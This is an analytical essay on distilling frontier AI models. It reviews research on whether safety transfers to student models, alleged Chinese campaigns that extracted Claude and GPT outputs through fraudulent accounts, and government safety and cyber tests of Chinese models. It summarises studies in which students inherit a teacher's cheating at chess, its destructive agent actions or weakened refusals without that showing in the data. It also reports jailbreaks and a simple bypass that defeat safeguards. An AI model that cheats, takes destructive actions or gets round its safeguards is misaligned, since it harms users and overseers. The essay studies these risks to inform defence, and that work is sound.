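Budathoki and colleagues emphasise the rows with chat markers, where training on plain text does far less harm, and they suggest it as a precaution. The plain-text rows make this look less like a cure. When tested on plain text, all three students that had trained on plain text were much less safe than before. The template seems partly to decide where the damage shows up. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the chat markers out, so hiding the damage there would not protect much. (On a second benchmark, HarmBench, the plain-text results were less regular,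 and one student even improved slightly.)

The distilled students' loss of safety looks like the kind that any further training can cause, and the teacher doesn't seem to be its source. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with chat markers, but no teacher, gave SORRY-Bench rates of 28.7%, 53.2% and 41.7%, close to the distilled students' figures. Training on a safe teacher's probabilities did not prevent the loss.

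Budathoki and colleagues did not test code or mathematics, which are what a frontier rival would mostly want.

### Students trained on refusals

The obvious remedy is to train the student on the teacher's refusals of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tried this by collecting o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and training three students on those answers with LoRA. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

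The teacher was very safe, with an attack success rate of 3.1%, but none of the students moved closer to that rate. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 5.7% to 8.3% and Gemma 2 2B's from 5.0% to 21.6%. Llama 3 8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not statistically significant. Larger students of up to 14 billion weights also became less safe, by between 0.9 and 8.4 percentage points. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA made little difference.

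This result is strange, since the training data consisted of a safe model's answers to dangerous questions. The kinds of answers it gave may help explain it. A judge model classed 57% as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, in which o1-mini stayed harmless but engaged with the subject, for example by discussing a controversial episode in history. Writing a boundary answer requires judging how far to go, and a student that copies the wording may learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where to stop.

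Zhang and colleagues then retrained the students without the boundary answers. Llama's attack success rate fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both lower than before distillation. Gemma's was 12.0%, still higher than before distillation. So refusals can pass from one company's model to another's through text alone, if the receiving company wants them and chooses the examples carefully. The students also got worse at mathematics. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, dropped from 70% to 61%.

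*ThinkSafe* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Safety examples written by a small Qwen model lowered a DeepSeek-distilled model's average rate of harmful answers by 14.3 percentage points. But training on another model's safety examples consistently hurt reasoning, in one case lowering a student model's score by 22.6 points. A company that distils to get a better reasoner would therefore be reluctant to train this way.

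Perhaps the student needs to see why the teacher refuses. Under a method called deliberative alignment, a reasoning model reads a written safety policy and reasons through each request before answering. The developer then removes the policy and trains the student on the reasoning and the answer. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried this with seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students.

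The students also retained some of their earlier behaviour. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many students that failed on one attempt answered safely on most of the others. In their unsafe answers, the students' token probabilities were closer to those of the models they had started from. The safe reasoning was apparently added to the earlier behaviour and doesn't always override it.

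Different aspects of safety can also change in different directions, and a single attack success rate would miss most of these changes. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-trained ones. Toxic answers to harmless prompts rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.3%, and stereotyped answers roughly doubled, from 4.9% to 10.5%, but in one test of attempts to extract private information, leaks fell from 96.5% to 49.7%.

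### Making transferred safety last

A student that has learned to refuse may not keep refusing, because the recipient will probably train it again. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of distillation produces safety that survives this further training.

Shang and colleagues' main teacher was SafeLM, whose developers had built safety into pre-training by rewriting risky web pages into safer text, refusal dialogues and educational articles. The student was an ordinary model of the same size, 1.7 billion weights. They trained the student using several distillation methods and included the same standard safety post-training data each time. They then fine-tuned each version on harmless school mathematics and measured the average attack success rate across four benchmarks.

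| Source of the model's safety | Before maths training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety post-training, no teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Ordinary post-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| SafeLM as teacher, off-policy | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SafeLM as teacher, on-policy | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| SafeLM itself, after post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% |

All of these look excellent before the maths training, so a test at that point would not have helped to choose between them. Afterwards, only the on-policy student of SafeLM held up reasonably well, and this required both that teacher and that method.

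The likely reason is that off-policy training covers only sentences the teacher wrote, and a safe teacher rarely gets halfway into a harmful answer, so the student never learns what to do from there. In on-policy training, the student does start harmful answers, and training on the teacher's probabilities makes it less likely to continue them. Consistent with this, Shang and colleagues found that on-policy training lowered the probability of harmful words far more than off-policy training did.

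The benefit carried over to larger students with a different vocabulary, though less strongly. After maths training, attacks on a Llama model with 8 billion weights succeeded 11.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% without the teacher. The advantage disappeared once deliberately harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data.

Another encouraging result is that distillation can pass on a teacher's lack of knowledge, and the effect can last through some further training. One of the *Deep Ignorance* models, which had never learned hazardous biology, was used as the teacher for a student that had. The student scored 31.3% on a test of the subject after distillation, and only 32.0% after further maths training. The score of a student that had gone through a standard unlearning method instead rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

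This is of little use to a rival who copies through an API, because even the off-policy student in the table learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which such a rival usually lacks. The on-policy method also needs the prompts from the safety pre-training. The experiment had only one safety-pretrained teacher, a tiny model with poor general ability. I think it is fairly safe to infer that a frontier rival training on saved text would do no better than the off-policy student at making the teacher's safety last.

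### Subliminal learning

In the examples so far, a trait passed to the student only when the training text displayed it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then has it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. A student trained on those lists sometimes starts to say its favourite animal is the cat.

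Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from that starting point by a small change δ, so its outputs on any prompt differ by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to the weights. A student that takes one small step to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's moves in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and δ is |Jδ|², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any prompts, even lists of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's change, or at worst not away from it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

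Weakened refusals can pass from teacher to student much as a taste for cats can. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They suppressed refusals in two teachers by adjusting the models' internal activity at five strengths, then had the teachers answer 1,000 harmless prompts. Each student started as a fresh copy of its teacher's original model and learned from those answers. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is the student's increase in attack success rate over the control, divided by the teacher's own increase.

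Llama 2 showed a threshold. A teacher with an attack success rate of 45% produced a student with a rate of only 5%, compared with 2% for the control. When the teacher's rate reached 94%, the student's jumped to 25%, a ratio of 0.25, and the ratio was 0.32 at the highest setting. Qwen 2.5 showed no such threshold. Its student reached 60% when the teacher was at 92%, a ratio of 0.61.

These are large effects from harmless prompts, but the test used only 100 harmful requests per student. The teachers also wrote ordinary answers rather than numbers, so some of the transfer may have come through visible style. A model with its refusals suppressed may write a little differently about everything, for instance with fewer warnings.

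Other experiments find that more complicated behaviour can pass:

- Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, altered a teacher so that it cheated at a chess game it could not win honestly. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.
- *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits, such as destructive actions when instructions were ambiguous, rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting despite filtering. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the students still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions.
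- In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a teacher instructed to be evil wrote data on unrelated subjects. As the amount of data grew, its students' unsafe answers rose from 2.0% to 33.7%. Their tendency to open with a refusal when asked for something harmful barely changed, so a test that counted refusals could have missed the problem.

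### How far the effect reaches

In most of these experiments, the student shared a base model with the teacher and often had access to the teacher's token probabilities. A rival of Anthropic or OpenAI would lack both advantages.

A student can pick up a teacher's behavior from far less data when it learns from the teacher's probabilities than when it sees only the text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned from the probabilities on 90,000 number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts. A student that saw only the text needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many, and peaked at 17.0%.

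Transfer also depends on whether the teacher and student share a base model, though less strictly than researchers first thought. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its unrelated answers. A Qwen student's score rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while a Nemotron student, which has a different base, scored 9.5%, no better than its control. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer of animal preferences between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. With text alone, this transfer was usually much weaker than in same-model pairs. Among Pythia students that showed a clear effect, the preference rose by a median of 35 percentage points when the teacher was the same model, and by 0.8 when it differed in both starting weights and the order of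 its training data. With token probabilities and on-policy training, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

Using the teacher as a grader may also transfer its traits to the student. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a grader's scores alone can transmit its traits, but detected no transfer when the grader and student were built on different models.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments it vanished when they trained all of the student's weights, and mostly faded when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt it had trained on and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but their model had only 160 million. Nobody has settled which result better predicts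 what would happen in a model thousands of times larger.

### Whether good traits could pass unnoticed

The mathematics is the same for good and bad traits, so the change δ could just as well be a dislike of causing harm. *Imprinting* (2026) offers some direct evidence. It distilled students on ordinary tasks from versions of Qwen3-32B that leaned towards avoiding harm or accepting it. All three students of the harm-avoiding teacher scored significantly higher for harm avoidance than students of the unmodified teacher. With Mistral teachers, the effect was weaker and depended on the pairing.

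Refusals probably transfer less easily than a general disposition because they are conditional. The model has to help with nearly everything and decline a few things. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teachers trained to refuse whenever a particular trigger appeared. The teachers did this almost perfectly. Students that learned from the teachers' text inherited little of the behavior, while students that learned from token probabilities could inherit substantially more. A trigger planted by researchers differs from a real sense of what is dangerous, but ordinary training text rarely exercises either.

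Applying these results to frontier models is extrapolation, since the students in these experiments had at most a few tens of billions of weights and usually far fewer. A rival that distils Claude on coding tasks would probably not pick up Claude's safety behaviour by accident, because its base model is unrelated to Claude and it trains on text that contains few refusals and comes without probabilities. The main factor in favour of transfer is the volume of text, since hidden transfer tends to grow with the amount of data. The rival's model might faintly inherit Claude's general manner, but the rival would be foolish to rely on that in place of its own safety training.

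If the recipient publishes its model's weights, other developers can train students from the same base model, with the published model as the teacher and all of its token probabilities available. Hidden traits pass most easily under these conditions. The recipient's weak safety could therefore spread to those students more readily than the originator's strong safety spread to the recipient.

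## The distillation campaigns alleged since 2024

Laboratory experiments on distillation use small models and at most a few million examples. The campaigns that American companies allege are far bigger. Anthropic alone attributes about 45 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies.

### Who has accused whom

OpenAI seems to have complained first. It began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. The News International reports that OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its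 model's hidden reasoning but, as CNAS notes, did not say who was behind it.

Anthropic's February post named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it accused Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models, of a bigger campaign than those of the other three combined. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter, counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5.

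The US government took up the accusations in April, with the Kratsios memorandum and then a State Department cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A day later Kratsios said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Moonshot denied it and credited its Kimi K3 model to its own innovations. In their joint advisory of September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI added StepFun and Z.AI to the list and said that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

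Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers, often called transfer stations. These resellers run large pools of fraudulent accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In the Alibaba campaign, each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic says a campaign is recognizable when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

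### What the companies asked for

The table combines Anthropic's two accounts with the advisory, which also covers other American models. "Agentic" work means tasks a model carries out by itself over many steps.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Sought from Claude, according to Anthropic | Sought from American models, according to the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
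| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Reasoning, software engineering |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Software engineering, mathematics |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, answer grading, censorship-safe answers | Legal work, writing, agentic functions, question answering |
| StepFun | No figure | | Coding, agentic functions |
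| Z.AI | No figure | | Reasoning |

Most of this is what one would expect a company to want from a better model, but answer grading is a little different. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, but whoever wrote the rubric decided what counted as a good answer. A rubric could include safety, though nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that DeepSeek's did.

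According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek did use Claude to teach its models one kind of restraint, the kind Chinese regulators care about.

No accuser has reported a company asking Claude how to refuse a dangerous request, such as one for a nerve agent. This is fairly weak evidence that no company did so, because the accusers were looking for valuable capabilities, and some of the advisory's categories, such as "SFT optimization" (supervised fine-tuning), are vague enough to include almost anything. But it fits the expectation that coding data contains few refusals. It also suggests that DeepSeek knows how to use a teacher model to make a student model more restrained. If its models refuse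 too little, DeepSeek probably gave refusals a low priority or has poor methods for teaching them, since it could have asked Claude for refusals too.

### How far to trust the accusations

Outsiders have not checked the counts. SCSP is a Washington think tank that shares the accusers' concerns, and its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* labels them provider-reported allegations. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February post it used the accusations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

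The counts also depend on judgments about which requests were for training, which can be hard to tell from the outside. The advisory says MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That is unauthorized use by a competitor, but it is distillation only if MiniMax also trained on the output.

On the other hand, Anthropic's attribution is fairly specific. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer use. Anthropic hasn't published the logs, but it says industry partners in some cases saw the same actors on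 their own platforms.

The best corroboration comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In another, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Both teams published this work openly. The known datasets are far smaller than 28.8 million exchanges, so the papers don't confirm Anthropic's numbers, but they are strong evidence that Chinese developers distill American models.

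The advisory is the most official of the accusations, but in places it is also the least careful. It says that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek could not have distilled either model by mid-2025, or used either to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025.

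DeepSeek reused the V3 name for later models, which explains part of this. V3.2, from December 2025, could have learned from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That would make the claim about V3 possible, but it wouldn't explain the dates. DeepSeek also released a revised R1 in May 2025 that might have drawn on Claude 3.7 or the previews of Gemini 2.5. The original R1 is still hard to explain, because the only models on the list that were clearly available before it are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model that Chinese academics were already distilling in 2024, but it isn't on the list.

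The most likely explanation is sloppy drafting that combined several campaigns in one sentence. Another sign of sloppiness is that the advisory lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot allegedly distilled. OpenAI gives away that model's weights, so Moonshot would have needed no fraudulent account to use it. But the agencies published no underlying evidence, as Chen and Li (2026) point out in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Readers can therefore judge the advisory only by its internal consistency, which is poor where it discusses DeepSeek.

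The agencies are more guarded about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

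A US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none is likely to be neutral.

The official's best argument is the volume of data. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the 16 million exchanges described in Anthropic's February post contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. CNAS, which cites both figures, concludes that even if the three companies split the exchanges, the data would exceed R1's dataset by orders of magnitude.

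MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax collected at least 120 billion tokens, or 19 times R1's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek collected between 1.4 and 3.8 billion, less than R1's fine-tuning data. Anthropic's numbers are therefore strong evidence that distillation mattered to MiniMax but weak evidence that it mattered to DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the argument. DeepSeek may have taken more from other providers, or from Anthropic without being caught.

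CNAS also has some circumstantial evidence. The industry that sells expert-written training data to American developers is relatively small in China, so Chinese companies have to get such data elsewhere. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Epoch AI measured some publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on specific benchmarks.

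The timing counts against the official's account. SCSP plots the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then widened to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the alleged campaigns from late 2024, so Chinese models did most of their catching up before the campaigns had run for long, and then fell further behind while the campaigns were well under way. However, these values are approximate readings from a chart, and developers may have been distilling well before anybody looked for it. SCSP also warns that convergence does not establish causation. Nor does the later widening, since the gap might have widened more without distillation.

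Chinese labs have also made advances of their own. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot with inventing its system for coordinating many agents at once. He supports sanctions for fraudulent extraction but expects that ending it would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

By late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences, and new American rules had restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to both changes. Because they came at about the same time, the delays don't show how much each contributed. Chips matter a lot by themselves, however. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if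 it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Distillation seems to have contributed substantially to China's AI progress, particularly in post-training and at some companies, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main reason for that progress.

### Whether distillation is theft

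Training a model on another model's outputs is not in itself illegal, as Reuters notes. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts forbid customers, with some exceptions, to build competing models this way. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that the companies themselves classed the campaigns as breaches of contract.

A criminal case would more likely rest on how the distillers got access. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud and to unauthorized access under US computer-crime law. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen logins for its OpenAI models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests how hard a judgment would be to enforce.

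Export controls don't fit well either. The US Commerce Department does not treat API access to a model as a controlled item, so CNAS warns that even blacklisting a company might not bar American providers from answering its requests. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), as of mid-October 2026 the US had not put the accused developers on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, for distillation. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that the American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

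China's Commerce Ministry calls the accusations groundless and accuses Washington of a double standard, saying that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. It has promised countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese developers. Some of the American industry is also uneasy. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face that urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorized data acquisition. All of these companies would probably lose from broad restrictions.

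The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and evaded restrictions, which the ministry's published reply doesn't address. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. If the allegations are true, "fraud" is a more accurate word than "theft" for what happened.

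None of this affects what a student model learns, since the training data is the same whether or not the teacher's owner agreed to its use. Permission could still matter for safety, because an originator that licensed its outputs for distillation could require the buyer to add safeguards and test the result. It cannot impose those terms on a company that distills in secret.

### Military use

Reuters also reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on defence uses of distillation, many of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes several. Researchers in a cyber-warfare unit of the People's Liberation Army used GPT-3.5 to summarize sensitive military source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. Researchers at a university with close links to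 the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that monitors social media.

These cases are better evidence of intent than of danger, because GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were not very capable by today's standards. In some of the other papers, distillation is mainly a way to shrink a model, for instance to fit an image-processing model on a drone, and Reuters doesn't link those papers to an American teacher model.

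Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. Refusals would do little to restrain an army, but the cyber-warfare unit did escape monitoring. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they moved the capability onto a closed military network, where OpenAI cannot see how they use it or ban them.

The Jamestown Foundation describes a paper in which researchers from the University of Science and Technology of China sought tools for avoiding detection in distillation attacks. If such tools work, the "watermarks" that Bessent mentioned will become less useful as evidence.

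### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

The advisory recommends that American developers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, this means reasoning in less depth, taking a different but still correct route to the answer, or varying the style, without telling the account holder. CyberInsider adds that developers could send suspicious requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic already did with Claude Fable. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes to their answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know.

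Nobody seems to have tested how altered answers would affect the safety of a student model. If the answers are shallower but correct, the main effect is probably a weaker student, as in Anthropic's experiment with summarized reasoning. A weaker model is less dangerous if misused. It might also be a bit more careless, because the material the developer withholds includes the teacher's checks of its own work.

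Deliberately wrong answers would be much riskier. A developer that put security flaws into its answers might cause a rival's model to develop the malicious behavior beyond coding that Betley, Tan and colleagues produced in GPT-4o. The rival's quality checks would make this worse in one respect, because tests catch code that doesn't run, and the flaws most likely to survive into the training data are those that tests miss, such as security holes. If the rival then published the weights, anyone who downloaded them could get a model that sabotages its users.

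The agencies don't recommend this, at least in SecureWorld's account, which mentions only correct reasoning. But a developer in a hurry could read "subtly alter" more broadly. Before trying this, the developer should test the effect on its own student model.

A developer could instead alter its answers to make the student safer, for example by attaching honest notes about limits to more of its working code. A distiller would have no reason to filter out working code because of such a note.

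## How the accused companies' models perform in safety tests

Outsiders can test the finished models, though they cannot inspect the data that Moonshot or Z.ai trained on. Government testers have examined models from three of the six accused companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and private researchers have run their own tests. These models usually perform worse on safety tests than the best American ones. Much of the difference comes from classifiers that American developers run on their own servers and that distillers could not have copied.

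### GLM-5.2

In July 2026, CAISI published the broadest official test, which covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June.

The testers sent 30 requests for help with hacking to GLM-5.2, each clearly stating a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. They then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and kept the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests with that jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

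GLM-5.2 was far more helpful when nobody mentioned a crime. It never refused on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, in which it had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack over as many as 300 messages. This kind of work is ambiguous because security companies also write exploits to show that a flaw is serious, but a criminal could make the same request without stating a motive.

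GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

The best results were on hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document for an AI agent to follow. No publicly available attack worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system that generated new attacks needed more attempts to hijack it than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for American closed models. Z.ai has a commercial reason to train against hijacking because customers will complain if their agents are hijacked, whereas few will complain that a model answers too many questions about viruses.

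In the safety tests, CAISI ran Claude and GPT models with their classifiers on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without any, as someone who downloads it would run it. That is the right comparison for judging how dangerous each model is in practice, but a poor way to find out whether Z.ai's training produces weaker refusals than Anthropic's, because a classifier may have blocked a question that Claude itself would have answered.

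In the same assessment, CAISI also ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off and their trained refusals in place, to measure their full ability. On ExploitBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 40.7%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Models that routinely refused could not have scored so well. So Anthropic and OpenAI seem to rely mainly on classifiers to stop exploit work, and GLM-5.2's training is not obviously more permissive than theirs.

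### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kratsios says the company built by copying Anthropic's Fable. A week later, before Moonshot had published the weights, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, released a joint test, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used all 41 ExploitBench tasks and The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

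| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks where the model could run any code it liked on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. Real networks would be harder to attack because the simulated one has no active defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms.

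Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, which is a bad result for a model that anyone can now download. But the test doesn't show that American models are better trained to refuse. The testers had again turned off those models' system-level safeguards, and the models carried out the attacks more successfully than Kimi K3 did.

### Earlier and later tests

UK AISI had already tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse-engineering tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model also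 got less far, but at that price an attacker can afford many more attempts.

In 2025 CAISI tested several of DeepSeek's models and then Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, CAISI recorded 16.7% for the original DeepSeek R1, 40% for both DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI did not test whether Kimi refuses dangerous requests, but it did test the model for political censorship. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, can evidently train a model to limit what it says when the company has a strong reason to.

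In May, CAISI (2026) published a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro that covered only capability. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

Moonshot's refusals have since improved, at least for direct requests. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026), a test by the research organization FAR.AI, found that Moonshot's newer model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. Testing only direct requests would have missed this weakness.

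American models also vary in how well they resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four American models reliably, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. The US agencies list versions of Gemini and Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied. Even a perfect copy of an originator's safeguards would therefore sometimes provide little protection.

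### Did Claude's classifiers limit what Kimi K3 could learn?

Kimi K3 rivals the best American models on many general benchmarks but is much worse at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained plenty of programming but very few exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests.

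The mechanism is plausible, for the same reason that coding data teaches few refusals. As evidence, The Decoder notes that the American models showed their full hacking skill only after the testers had turned off the safeguards. This shows that a distiller would have had trouble getting such answers, but not that Kimi K3 would have been much better at exploits if Moonshot had got them.

An ordinary lag could explain most of the gap. Kimi K3's 32% is not far below the 40.7% that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5, which came out about three months earlier. The two tests seem roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. The leading American models had reached 76% by July, so a company only a few months behind would score far below them even if no classifier had ever blocked it.

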